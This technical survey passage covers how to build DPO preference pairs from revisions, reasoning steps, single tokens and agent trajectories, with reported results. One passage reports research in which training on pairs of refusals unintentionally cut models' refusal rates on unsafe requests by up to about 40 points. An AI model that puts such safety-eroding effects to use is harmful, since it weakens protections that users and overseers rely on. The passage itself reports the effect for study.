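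The best evidence that training on revisions can improve a model's first attempts comes from reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model attempt a task, receive a critique from a much larger Qwen model and revise its answer. They then trained the model to produce good revisions from the original prompt alone. Each revision's advantage was its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. Like a correction pair, this compares a revision with the attempts before it, so it still gives a training signal when every revision passes.

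They compared this with GRPO on first attempts only and GRPO on both attempts. These are the results for first attempts without feedback, on three kinds of puzzle and a set of competition maths problems:

| Test | GRPO, first attempts | GRPO, both attempts | Learning from revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% |
| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% |
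| MATH500 | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% |

The gains were large on puzzles but only about two points in maths. Except on Binary Matrix, rewarding both attempts did not improve the first one, so a model can learn to use feedback well and still not get better at solving problems without it.

In theory, Song and colleagues should have corrected for the change of context by multiplying each revision's contribution by

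$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_1\mid x, y_0, c)}$$

where $y_1$ is the revision. When they tried this, training became unstable, even with limits on the ratio, and leaving the correction out gave better results. This is some support for ignoring the mismatch in DPO pairs as well, though they didn't test DPO.

Better feedback also produces better training data. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a model to reproduce, without feedback, the output probabilities it had with feedback. Critiquing each step of the model's own attempt beat showing it the reference solution by 5.27 percentage points, and it also beat stating only whether the answer was correct. According to their analysis, the critique changed the probabilities mainly where the reasoning had failed and left the correct parts alone.

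### Teaching the model to correct

To train a model to correct its mistakes, a developer can sample several revisions from the same history and pair one that passes with one that fails. Both revisions then answer the same prompt, so a difference in information can't explain why only one passed. The chance of getting such a pair follows the formula for independent samples, with the success rate of revisions in place of the solve rate. If helpful feedback leads 90% of revisions to pass, eight revisions include both a pass and a failure 57% of the time.

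These pairs suit a coding assistant that can run tests while it works. They are less useful for a model that gets only one try, given what Song and colleagues found about first attempts.

The histories go out of date as the model changes. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports an experiment in which a model fine-tuned on a fixed set of corrections got better at correcting first attempts written by its original version, but worse at correcting its own. A same-history pair therefore needs a recent failure in the prompt as well as recent revisions.

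Models can also fall into repeating themselves. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, used reinforcement learning to train models to answer twice without outside feedback, and the second answer soon became the same as the first in most cases. They had more success when the model first checked its answer and revised it only if it found an error. On MATH500, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had these accuracies:

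| Training | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 52.4% |
| Always answer twice | 62.1% | 64.0% |
| Check, then revise if needed | 62.2% | 65.2% |

Most of the improvement appeared in the first answer, and revision added only three points. When both outputs in a pair follow the same history, a revision that repeats the failed answer fails again and can serve as the rejected output, so DPO would directly discourage copying.

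The untrained model got slightly worse when it revised, which points to another gap in correction pairs. The attempt in the prompt is always a failure, so the model never sees a correct answer that it should leave alone. This matters only if the model must decide for itself when to stop, rather than a verifier ending the loop after a pass. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) trains the model to rephrase correct attempts and start again on wrong ones. It also trains the model to write the final response from the prompt alone, so the same dataset teaches both revision and direct answering.

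### Preferring whole histories

The third format treats the attempt, the check and the correction as a single output. *SVSR* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that reason about images. The model writes several such outputs for a question, and a stronger model ranks them by the final answer, the coherence of the reasoning and the quality of the checks. The best and worst form a preference pair, and *SVSR* regularly generates new pairs with the current model.

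A successful history can contain mistakes, and ordinary DPO makes those mistakes more probable too. In the problem about Natalia's clips, suppose the model answers 144, finds the error and ends with 72 in the chosen history, but answers 24 and then 36 in the rejected one. Training on this pair encourages the model to begin with 144.

*DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training only on the last answer in each history, with everything before it as the prompt. It uses weighted fine-tuning rather than DPO. Apart from a penalty for repeated answers, a history that succeeds at turn $L$ gets a reward of $\gamma^{L-1}$, where $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward is 1 for success at the first turn and 0.81 for success at the third. Histories with higher rewards get more weight in training. A developer using DPO could apply this idea by preferring histories that succeed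 sooner. If a test program or another model wrote the feedback, the loss should skip those tokens, since the policy didn't produce them.

It is also possible to give each side of a pair its own context. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, do this as part of a reinforcement learning method. They sample eight answers to a maths problem. If all eight fail, GPT-4o writes feedback and the model answers eight more times, with at most two rounds of feedback. If the new answers are mixed, GRPO compares them with each other. If all of them pass, the method pairs them with the previous failures and uses a loss similar to DPO's:

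$$-\log\sigma\big(\tau\,[\,s(y^+;\,c_t) - s(y^-;\,c_{t-1}) - m\,]\big)$$

Here $s$ is an output's log-ratio divided by its length, $c_t$ is the context with the latest feedback, and $c_{t-1}$ is the context in which the failed attempt was generated. The constant $\tau$ has the same role as $\beta$, and $m$ is an optional margin.

Li and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model without giving it feedback. Leaving out this loss lowered accuracy from 24.0% to 19.7% on AIME 2024 and from 78.7% to 76.1% on MATH500. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the first difference is little more than one question. Still, training with feedback in the prompt improved answers given without it, unlike in most of Song and colleagues' tests. One weakness is that, after the first round of feedback, the loss makes failed answers less likely under the original prompt but makes correct answers more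 likely only under the prompt with feedback. It therefore doesn't determine which answers become more likely under the original prompt.

### When the correct output becomes less likely

Even when both outputs share a prompt, likelihood displacement can spoil training. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a correct program from −40 to −45 and that of the faulty version from −42 to −60. The log-ratios are −5 and −18, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 1.3. The correct program is now about 150 times less probable than before, although the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.241.

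Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, show that this can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more probable. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" became more probable.

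The cause is how a model scores tokens. At each position, the model computes an internal vector, and a token's score is the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector. DPO moves the internal vector along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors. If those two vectors are similar, subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share, including the part that carries their common meaning.

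Take made-up vectors of (−1, 0.2) for "No", (−1.2, −0.3) for "Never" and (1, 0.2) for "Yes". The difference between the first two is (0.2, 0.5). A small step in that direction changes the scores in proportion to these inner products:

- "No": $-1\times0.2 + 0.2\times0.5 = -0.10$
- "Never": $-1.2\times0.2 - 0.3\times0.5 = -0.39$
- "Yes": $1\times0.2 + 0.2\times0.5 = 0.30$

"No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both. Training also changes the tokens' vectors, which favours "No", so the outcome depends on the model.

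For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $E_w$ and $E_l$ be the sums of the internal vectors over all positions in the chosen and rejected outputs:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle E_w, E_l\rangle - \lVert E_w\rVert^2$$

The higher a pair's CHES score, the more the chosen output's probability should fall during training. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, ranking the groups by CHES gave the same order as ranking them by how much the chosen outputs' probability fell. With the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen outputs became more probable.

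### Are near-identical pairs the problem?

Razin and colleagues grouped pairs by edit distance and found that it didn't predict displacement. In almost all the groups, the chosen outputs became more probable. Pal and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that displacement comes from pairs that differ by few edits, which would make a program and its correction a bad case and a pair that differs by a single token the worst.

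The CHES formula helps to reconcile the two views. Two identical outputs score zero. If $E_w$ and $E_l$ have the same norm, no pair can score above zero, so near-identical pairs are the most exposed to likelihood displacement. A pair can still score above zero if the rejected output is longer, because $E_l$ then sums more terms. Razin and colleagues saw this pattern in their high-scoring pairs. They also tested general instruction data, which probably contains few pairs as close as a program and its fix.

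Wu and colleagues' results suggest that similarity harms training on code, since masking the shared lines made training much better. Benchmark scores alone can't show whether displacement was the cause. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also identifies similarity in meaning as an important factor, and found that chosen outputs lost probability on test data as well as on the training pairs.

Training on pairs of two acceptable outputs can make a model worse. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2B refuse unsafe requests more often, training each model on pairs of its own outputs. For over 70% of the prompts, both outputs were refusals. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma, because training the models to prefer one refusal over another shifted probability to answers that complied.

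The same situation arises when a verifier wrongly fails a correct output on an easy prompt, because the resulting pair contains two correct outputs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that the danger is greater in mathematics than in open-ended writing because few responses to a math problem are correct. Probability taken from a correct solution is therefore likely to go to a wrong one.

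### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to remove the pairs with high scores. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues adjusted CHES for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. This stopped the refusal rate from falling and raised it more than adding a likelihood term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but keeping more brought the problem back. A developer who has generated several revisions per task may not want to discard at least 85% of the pairs.

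DPO-Positive, the loss that Pal and colleagues proposed, keeps the pairs but adds a penalty when the chosen output becomes less probable than under the reference policy:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \lambda\max(0,\,-h(y_w))\,\big]\Big)$$

In the example above, $h(y_w)$ is −5. With $\lambda = 5$, the bracket becomes $13 - 25 = -12$ and the loss rises to 1.46, more than double its starting value. Under ordinary DPO, the same update lowers the loss. If the chosen output becomes more probable, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's.

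Keeping the chosen output's probability from falling doesn't guarantee a better model. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) tested two remedies, the added likelihood term and Cal-DPO, on general preference data with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Cal-DPO adjusts the implicit reward to stop the chosen output's reward from falling. Both remedies scored only about half as high as ordinary DPO. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a likelihood term largely prevented the fall in the chosen output's probability, but the model still lost ability on tasks outside its training. The paper had no run without the term, so the term may have reduced those losses.

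Other work changes the loss more deeply. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence behind DPO with other divergences, chosen to avoid driving the probabilities of both responses towards zero. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that outputs are suppressed most severely when their probability is already low. This is a particular concern for revisions placed under the original prompt, since the model may have been unlikely to write them without feedback.

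For corrected code, the IterPref results favour masking over a likelihood term. In the two models tested with and without the term, adding it to ordinary DPO lowered average scores by 1.9 and 1.0 points, while masking the unchanged lines raised them by 3.3 and 5.5 points.

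## Pairing single reasoning steps and tokens

IterPref could isolate a bug because the failed program and its correction shared most of their lines. Two independently sampled solutions to a maths problem rarely overlap that much, and a verdict on the final answer doesn't show where the failed one went wrong. In the problem about Natalia's clips, output B correctly halves 48 but then stops at 24. If a developer pairs it with output D, which multiplies 48 by one and a half, DPO lowers the probability of the correct halving as well as the early stop.

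In DPO, an output's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) note in *TIS-DPO* that DPO therefore treats all the tokens of an output alike, although even chosen outputs contain poor ones.

If both outputs start with the same partial solution $u$, its log-ratio cancels in the DPO loss, so $u$ works as an extension of the prompt. If the developer also cuts both outputs off one step after $u$, the pair compares two choices at a single point. In the problem about Natalia's clips, the prompt could be the question plus the sentence that she sold 24 clips in May. The chosen step would add 48 and 24, and the rejected step would give 24 as the answer.

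### Estimating success from a partial solution

A developer can rank steps without human labels by checking where they lead:

1. Take a partial solution.
2. Sample several possible next steps.
3. After each step, sample $N$ rollouts to the end of the solution and run the verifier on them.
4. Use the share that pass as an estimate of the probability of success after that step.
5. Pair a step that has a high estimate with one that has a low estimate, using the question and the partial solution as the prompt.

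Suppose 14 of 16 rollouts pass after the model halves 48, and 2 of 16 pass after it doubles 48. The estimates are 0.875 and 0.125, so halving becomes the chosen step. In the two rollouts that passed after doubling, the model may have corrected its mistake. The estimate measures how often the current policy succeeds from a given point, not whether the step is correct.

Restarting is easy here because a partial solution is only text. If an agent has changed files, its environment must also be restored. Verifier errors also affect the measured difference in success rates. With the rates $s$ and $f$ from the section on verifiers, the measured difference is, on average, the true difference multiplied by $s-f$. For example, at $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, a true difference of 0.2 is measured as 0.17 on average.

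*GPO* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for ranking steps this way. Define the advantage $A$ of a step $a$ as the probability of success after it minus the probability before it. In the idealised case, DPO on steps ranked by advantage has the optimum

$$\pi(a\mid x,u) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x,u)\,e^{A/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a step that raises the chance of success by 0.2 becomes about 7.4 times as probable, before rescaling. But an ordinary pair records only which step was better, so the loss can't distinguish an advantage of 0.01 from one of 0.5. *CPL* (2024) therefore puts the estimated advantages into the loss. In *GPO*'s own experiments, a version of DPO that concentrates on critical steps beat ordinary DPO on all seven reported scores, by about one to seven points.

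### Pairs at the first wrong step

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) builds its pairs around the first mistake in a failed solution. The prompt includes the correct steps before the mistake, the rejected output is the mistaken step, and the chosen output is a correct step in its place. The method ignores everything after the mistake because later steps can be sound. Output C, for example, wrongly doubles 48 to get 96, then correctly adds 48 to reach 144. Penalising the addition would teach the model nothing useful.

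Training on about 10,000 such pairs for fewer than 500 steps raised accuracy on MATH by nearly 3% for models with over 70 billion parameters. Qwen2-72B-Instruct reached 70.8% on MATH and 94.0% on GSM8K. Lai and colleagues also found that the model's own text made better training data than text from people or GPT-4, which was too unlike what the model generates.

In *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), Xu, Mao and colleagues object that finding the first mistake relies heavily on people or GPT-4, and that the method neglects all the other steps. They train a process reward model to score each step of a solution, and use its scores for the whole chain. Mohsin and colleagues also used a process reward model when they ran Step-DPO as a baseline, with labels based on at least eight completions sampled from each step. *CPL* argues that pairs at the first error may be more accurate but explore too little of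 the space of possible solutions.

### Pairs from tree search

Tree search explores more widely. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024) build a tree whose nodes are partial solutions and whose branches are possible next steps. The search starts at the question and repeatedly follows the step with the highest value of

$$Q(u,a) + c\,p(a\mid u)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(u)}}{1+N(u,a)}$$

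Here $Q$ is the step's estimated value, $p$ is its length-adjusted probability under the policy, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ is a constant. The second term shrinks as a step's visit count grows, so the search mostly follows promising steps but still tries rarely visited ones. When the search reaches the edge of the tree, it adds new steps, continues to a final answer, and then updates the values and visit counts along the path back to the question. The values combine the correctness of the final answer with the model's confidence in the solution so far.

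At each depth, the step with the highest $Q$ among its siblings becomes the chosen output and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected output. A step that the search has seldom visited has an unreliable $Q$, so Xie and colleagues soften the labels. For a margin $M$, the loss is

$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(M) - \alpha\log\sigma(-M), \qquad \alpha = \frac{N_l}{N_w+N_l}$$

where $N_w$ and $N_l$ are the visits to the chosen and rejected steps. This loss is lowest at $M = \log(N_w/N_l)$. With 30 visits to the chosen step and 10 to the rejected one, the target margin is about 1.1, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening it. If the rejected step has more visits, the target is negative and training favours the step labelled as worse.

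The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and compared step pairs with whole-response pairs at a similar sampling budget:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 75.9% | 28.9% | 60.6% | 54.1% |
| Whole-response pairs | 79.7% | 32.9% | 75.3% | 63.1% |
| Step pairs | 80.7% | 32.2% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| Step pairs, reference solutions in the search | 81.8% | 34.7% | – | – |

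Without reference solutions, training on step pairs scored about one point higher than training on whole-response pairs on two benchmarks and 0.7 points lower on MATH. The large gain was on CommonsenseQA, but fine-tuning the model to answer without any reasoning scored even higher there, at 79.3%.

Reference solutions helped on MATH because they raised the accuracy of the training labels from 81.2% to 97.9%. Without an example answer in the prompt, the model's confidence scores on MATH separated its good work from its bad work no better than chance (an AUC of 48.1, where 50 is chance). The AUC rose to 76.6 when the prompt included an example answer.

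### Pairs ranked by estimated process rewards

In *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran rollouts for about a tenth of their logic questions, because running them for every question takes a lot of compute. They restarted the model from intermediate points, counted the completions that reached the right answer, and trained a process reward model to predict the count. The reward model then scored solutions to all the questions.

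Jiao and colleagues scored a solution by predicting, at each intermediate point, the probability that at least two completions would succeed, then multiplying these probabilities. This penalises length, because ten points at 0.95 give a score of 0.60 and twenty give 0.36. In addition to the usual pairs that prefer a passing solution over a failing one, they paired two correct solutions whenever one's score exceeded the other's by more than a set margin. These are still pairs of whole solutions, so the rewards determine which solution is preferred but don't direct the update to particular steps.

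The margin mattered a great deal on LogiQA-v2, a set of logic questions, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model:

| Required lead | Added pairs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No added pairs | 0 | 54.4% |
| 0.7 | 14,678 | 54.3% |
| 0.5 | 27,682 | 55.5% |
| 0.3 | 46,318 | 50.4% |

At a lead of 0.3, the added pairs made the model worse than ordinary DPO, probably because too many were in the wrong order. The best setting gained 1.1 points here and 2.4 in the main comparison, where ordinary DPO scored 53.1%. In maths, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gained 2.2 points on GSM8K and lost 0.3 on MATH. The reasoning may have improved more than the scores did. On 261 logic questions that both models answered correctly, GPT-4 preferred the solutions from the model trained with process rewards about 68% of the time.

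### Pivotal token search

A step can still contain dozens of tokens that make no difference to the outcome. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024, *Phi-4 Technical Report*) built preference pairs from single tokens when they trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model. They call a token pivotal if generating it sharply changes the probability of success.

In one maths solution by GPT-4o, the word "negative" raised the probability of a correct answer, and a later token, the letter "a" after an opening bracket, lowered it. The solution ended correctly, so ordinary DPO would have reinforced both tokens. It would have reinforced the harmful token especially strongly because that token had a probability of only 0.12.

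The search for pivotal tokens is a recursive bisection:

1. Keep questions with a solve rate between 0.2 and 0.8, since pivotal tokens are rare on very easy or very hard ones.
2. Take a full solution and estimate the probability of success before and after it.
3. If the two estimates differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.2, stop.
4. Otherwise, split the sequence in two and repeat the test on each part.
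5. When a part is a single token and the change still reaches the threshold, record the token as pivotal.
6. Use the question and everything before the token as the prompt, and pair a token that raises the probability of success with one that lowers it.

Suppose a passage has eight tokens, and the probability of success is 0.5 up to the fourth token, 0.85 after the fifth and sixth, and 0.8 after the last two. The ends differ by 0.3, so the search splits the passage in half. The first half shows no change, so the search discards it. Two more splits isolate the fifth token, using estimates at five positions instead of nine. However, the search can miss tokens whose effects cancel out. If the second token had raised the probability to 0.8 and the third had lowered it back to 0.5, the first half would still have shown no change.

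Pivotal tokens often aren't mistakes. In one of the report's examples, multiplying both sides of an equation by each denominator is as valid as cross-multiplying, but the model succeeds more often when it cross-multiplies. Training on the pair teaches the model to choose the method it handles better.

The search supplied roughly 247,000 training examples, over half of them from multiple-choice questions. Phi-4 trained on these first and then on about 850,000 pairs of whole responses ranked by GPT-4o. Abdin and colleagues also tested each stage alone:

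| Benchmark | Before DPO | Single-token pairs | Judged whole responses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| HumanEval | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended, GPT-4 as judge) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |

Single-token pairs produced most of the gain on MATH, and the judged pairs added only half a point. But the two stages used different prompts and label sources. The table can't show how much of the gain came from isolating the token, because it has no run trained on whole solutions to the same questions, ranked by the same answer checks.

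### How many rollouts a gap needs

A success estimate from $N$ rollouts is a sample proportion, so the standard error of the difference between two estimates is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{N} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{N}}$$

This is largest when both probabilities are near 0.5, the middle of the range that Phi-4's filter keeps:

| Rollouts at each point | Standard error | Chance of an estimated gap of 0.2 or more when both true values are 0.5 |
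|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.18 | 22% |
| 64 | 0.09 | 3% |
| 256 | 0.04 | under 0.01% |

With 16 rollouts, a gap of 0.2 between two steps is barely more than one standard error, and more than a fifth of comparisons between equally good steps would produce a gap at least that large. With 64 rollouts, the same gap is over two standard errors, because quadrupling the number of rollouts halves the standard error.

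Selecting pairs with the largest gaps in estimated success rate makes sampling noise a bigger problem. Suppose ten candidate steps all have a true success rate of 50%. With 16 rollouts each, the highest and lowest estimates will differ by about 0.38 on average, and with 64 by about 0.19. Comparing more candidates widens this spurious gap. A rule that pairs the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest-scoring one would turn the noise into a preference that looks confident.

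A simple safeguard is to select the pair with one set of rollouts and then estimate both steps again with a fresh set. The chance results that led to the pair's selection don't bias the second estimate, and only the selected pairs need the extra rollouts.

### Cliff tokens

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, replaced the fixed threshold with one that allows for sampling noise. They ran 64 rollouts from every token position and called a token a cliff if the estimated probability of success fell by more than

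$$0.1 + 1.645\times\text{SE}$$

At a starting value of 0.70, the threshold is a fall of about 0.24, so a fall to 0.45 just qualifies but a fall to 0.50 doesn't. Across seven models and three sets of maths problems, 1,610 solutions contained 709 cliff tokens.

To check that these tokens cause failures, Ko and colleagues took failed solutions and sampled new rollouts from just before and just after the first cliff. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM1K, a set of problems modelled on GSM8K, 60% of the rollouts from just before the cliff succeeded, compared with 23% from just after it. But about a third of the solutions that contained a cliff still reached the right answer, and the token at the cliff need not itself be an error.

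The fresh rollouts also show the effect of selection. An estimated fall could count as a cliff only if it was at least 0.18, but the average fall on retesting was smaller than that in 10 of the 19 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen3 4B on GSM1K it was only 0.02, though from just four solutions. Chance is a likely reason. By the same formula, a 300-token solution whose true success rate stayed at 50% would produce about one false cliff.

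Ko and colleagues sorted the cliffs into three types. They then built preference pairs from the GSM8K training problems by testing the ten most probable tokens at each cliff, with 64 rollouts each. Every alternative that was not itself a cliff became a chosen token, with the cliff token as the rejected one. Separate training runs used each type, and the last column shows how training changed the probability of cliff tokens of the same type in other problems:

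| Type | What the model did | Probability before training | Change, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Wrote its most probable token with near certainty | 99.9% | 0 to −0.06 points |
| Uncertain | Wrote its most probable token but had real alternatives | 56% to 63% | −1.6 to −5.0 points |
| Sampled-off | Wrote a token that was not the most probable | 20% to 29% | −0.1 to −2.7 points |

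Token probabilities at deterministic cliffs hardly change because a small change $\delta$ in a token's score changes its probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\delta$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.24 when $p$ is 60% but only 0.001 when $p$ is 99.9%. DPO can also reduce its loss without fixing the problem. If the chosen token's probability rises from 0.01% to 0.03%, its log-ratio rises by 1.1, but the model still writes the cliff token almost every time.

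Accuracy on GSM8K's test problems followed a similar pattern:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2% | 39.3% | 61.5% |
| DPO on whole solutions | 83.2% | 40.8% | 63.0% |
| Deterministic cliffs | 82.1% | 41.5% | 63.7% |
| Uncertain cliffs | 84.6% | 44.5% | 66.8% |
| Sampled-off cliffs | 83.1% | 45.6% | 66.8% |

On MATH500, the better of the uncertain and sampled-off versions gained 2.7, 4.2 and 3.3 points, while DPO on whole solutions changed accuracy by −0.5, 2.1 and 1.0 points. Adding the deterministic cliffs to the other two types did not consistently help.

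Part of the advantage of uncertain cliffs over deterministic cliffs came from having more data. When Ko and colleagues cut all three sets to the same size, the lead of uncertain cliffs on GSM8K shrank from 2.5 to 0.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.1 to 0.8 for Qwen3. For Llama 3.2 1B, deterministic cliffs did better. The changes in probability don't fully explain the gains either. Training on deterministic cliffs improved both small models by 2.2 points although it barely changed the probability of such tokens. Single-token pairs can also suffer from likelihood displacement.

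### What the labels cost

Rollouts from every token of a solution with $T$ tokens require about

$$\frac{NT^2}{2}$$

new tokens, because a rollout from position $t$ must write the remaining $T-t$. With 64 rollouts, a 300-token solution needs about 2.9 million tokens, enough to write 9,600 complete solutions. A 10,000-token solution would need 3.2 billion. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 hours on A100 processors for their 1,610 solutions, or about two and a half hours each. That total doesn't include the search for training pairs.

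Estimating success only at the ends of steps takes far less compute. If the 300-token solution has ten equal steps, the compute falls to roughly a thirtieth, although testing several candidates for each step raises it again. Checking at regular intervals also saves tokens but is less precise. When Ko and colleagues compared estimates only every four tokens, they found 41% of the cliffs. They attribute the misses to recoveries within the interval. Chance errors could also contribute, since an estimate that is too low at one position will usually be higher at the next.

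Some methods avoid rollouts from partial solutions. *TIS-DPO* estimates each token's importance by comparing its probability under two models, one inclined towards good outputs and one towards bad ones. Ko and colleagues tested a related method, cDPO, which trains one copy of the model on correct solutions and another on wrong ones, then compares the two to weight the tokens of rejected solutions. On GSM8K, cDPO came within half a point of the best single type of cliff for all three models. On MATH500, it trailed by 1.7, 3.3 and 0.9 points.

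## Mining pairs from agents' trajectories

An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a web browser, so its actions change things outside its own text. It takes an action, reads the observation the environment returns, and chooses its next action. The full sequence of actions and observations is called a trajectory, and the verifier often returns a result only at the end.

Suppose an agent has to report a broken printer through a web form and mark the report as high priority. Two attempts go like this:

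| Step | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the form from the menu | Finds the form with the site's search |
| 2 | Types a description | Types the same description |
| 3 | Sets the priority to High | Sets the priority to Low |
| 4 | Submits | Submits |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

B went wrong at step 3, but the verdict doesn't show which step failed. If a developer simply labels A as preferred over B, training also penalizes B's harmless search and correct description.

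### Which tokens enter the loss

The probability of a trajectory combines the policy's probability for each action with the environment's probability for each observation. The environment's part doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it cancels in the log-ratio:

$$h(\tau) = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x, a_1, o_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid x, a_1, o_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_{t-1})}$$

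Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, including any reasoning the model writes before it, and $o_t$ is the observation that follows. Observations stay in the context, but only the model's own tokens count towards the loss.

Training software has to mask the text that tools return, such as web pages and error messages, because a language model can assign probabilities to that text too. Without the mask, DPO would make the pages in passing attempts more probable and the error messages in failed ones less probable. Verma (2026) warns in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that fine-tuning on tool results teaches a model to invent them instead of calling the tool.

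A mask can also remove too much. Verma describes how Qwen3.5's chat template lacks the markers that a common training library uses to find the model's turns, so the mask can exclude every token. In DPO, both log-ratios would then stay at zero and the loss at 0.693. A quick check is to confirm that the mask selects some tokens and to read one example with it overlaid.

### Expert successes against the agent's failures

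An early method, exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), pairs whole trajectories. In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on expert trajectories, then had it attempt each training task once. If the model's reward differed from the expert's, the trajectory with the higher reward, normally the expert's, became the chosen output. After DPO on these pairs, the new agent could attempt the same tasks again to produce new failures.

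They tested ETO on a simulated online shop (WebShop), text-based science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household tasks (ALFWorld). These are average rewards out of 100, where "new" means variations absent from training, such as boiling lead instead of water:

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert trajectories | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
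| Fine-tuning, with the agent's own successes added | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| Online reinforcement learning (PPO) | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO had the best score in every column, and its largest gain was on new ScienceWorld tasks. But performance on WebShop and ScienceWorld rose for only two rounds and then declined, and on ALFWorld the agent did worse after the second and third rounds than before ETO. Song and colleagues suggest that the agent overfitted, since the tasks and expert trajectories stayed the same in every round.

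ETO also needs an agent that is already fairly competent. Without expert fine-tuning, the Llama 2 model scored 17.9 on WebShop, and DPO on pairs of its own trajectories lowered its score to 12.5. Fine-tuning on its own successes raised the score to 48.4, and DPO after that raised it to 51.2.

In a later comparison, however, ETO did worse than fine-tuning on expert successes alone. Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, tested ETO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The ETO agent succeeded on 42.0% of WebShop tasks and 57.5% of ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 46.4% and 61.0% for the fine-tuning baseline.

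Song and colleagues acknowledge that ETO treats a failed agent as if it had gone wrong from its first action. They also tried pairs of single actions, following the expert up to some step, letting the agent choose the next action and judging that action by the final reward. With ETO's settings, the WebShop score fell to 8.3. A lower learning rate and a larger $\beta$ brought it back to 62.8, still slightly below the starting score. They suspect that the final reward was a poor measure of a single action's quality, so these narrower pairs are useful only if their labels are reliable.

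### Ranking whole attempts

In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took both the chosen and the rejected trajectory in each pair from the agent. OffSeeker is an 8-billion-parameter model that researches questions on the web. After fine-tuning, it made several attempts at each question, and another language model scored them for logical consistency, factual correctness and overall quality. Zhou and colleagues paired each of the two highest-scoring trajectories with each of the two lowest-scoring ones and kept only the pairs in which the chosen trajectory scored higher, which left about 21,000.

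DPO on these pairs improved all six benchmark scores, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The largest gain was on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, where the score rose from 47.6 to 51.5. There was no comparison with another way of choosing pairs, so the gains don't show that this rule is better than, say, pairing the best attempt with the worst. Requiring the preferred attempt to score higher removes only ties. If a question had just four attempts, the second-best would be paired with the third-best, which might be almost as good.

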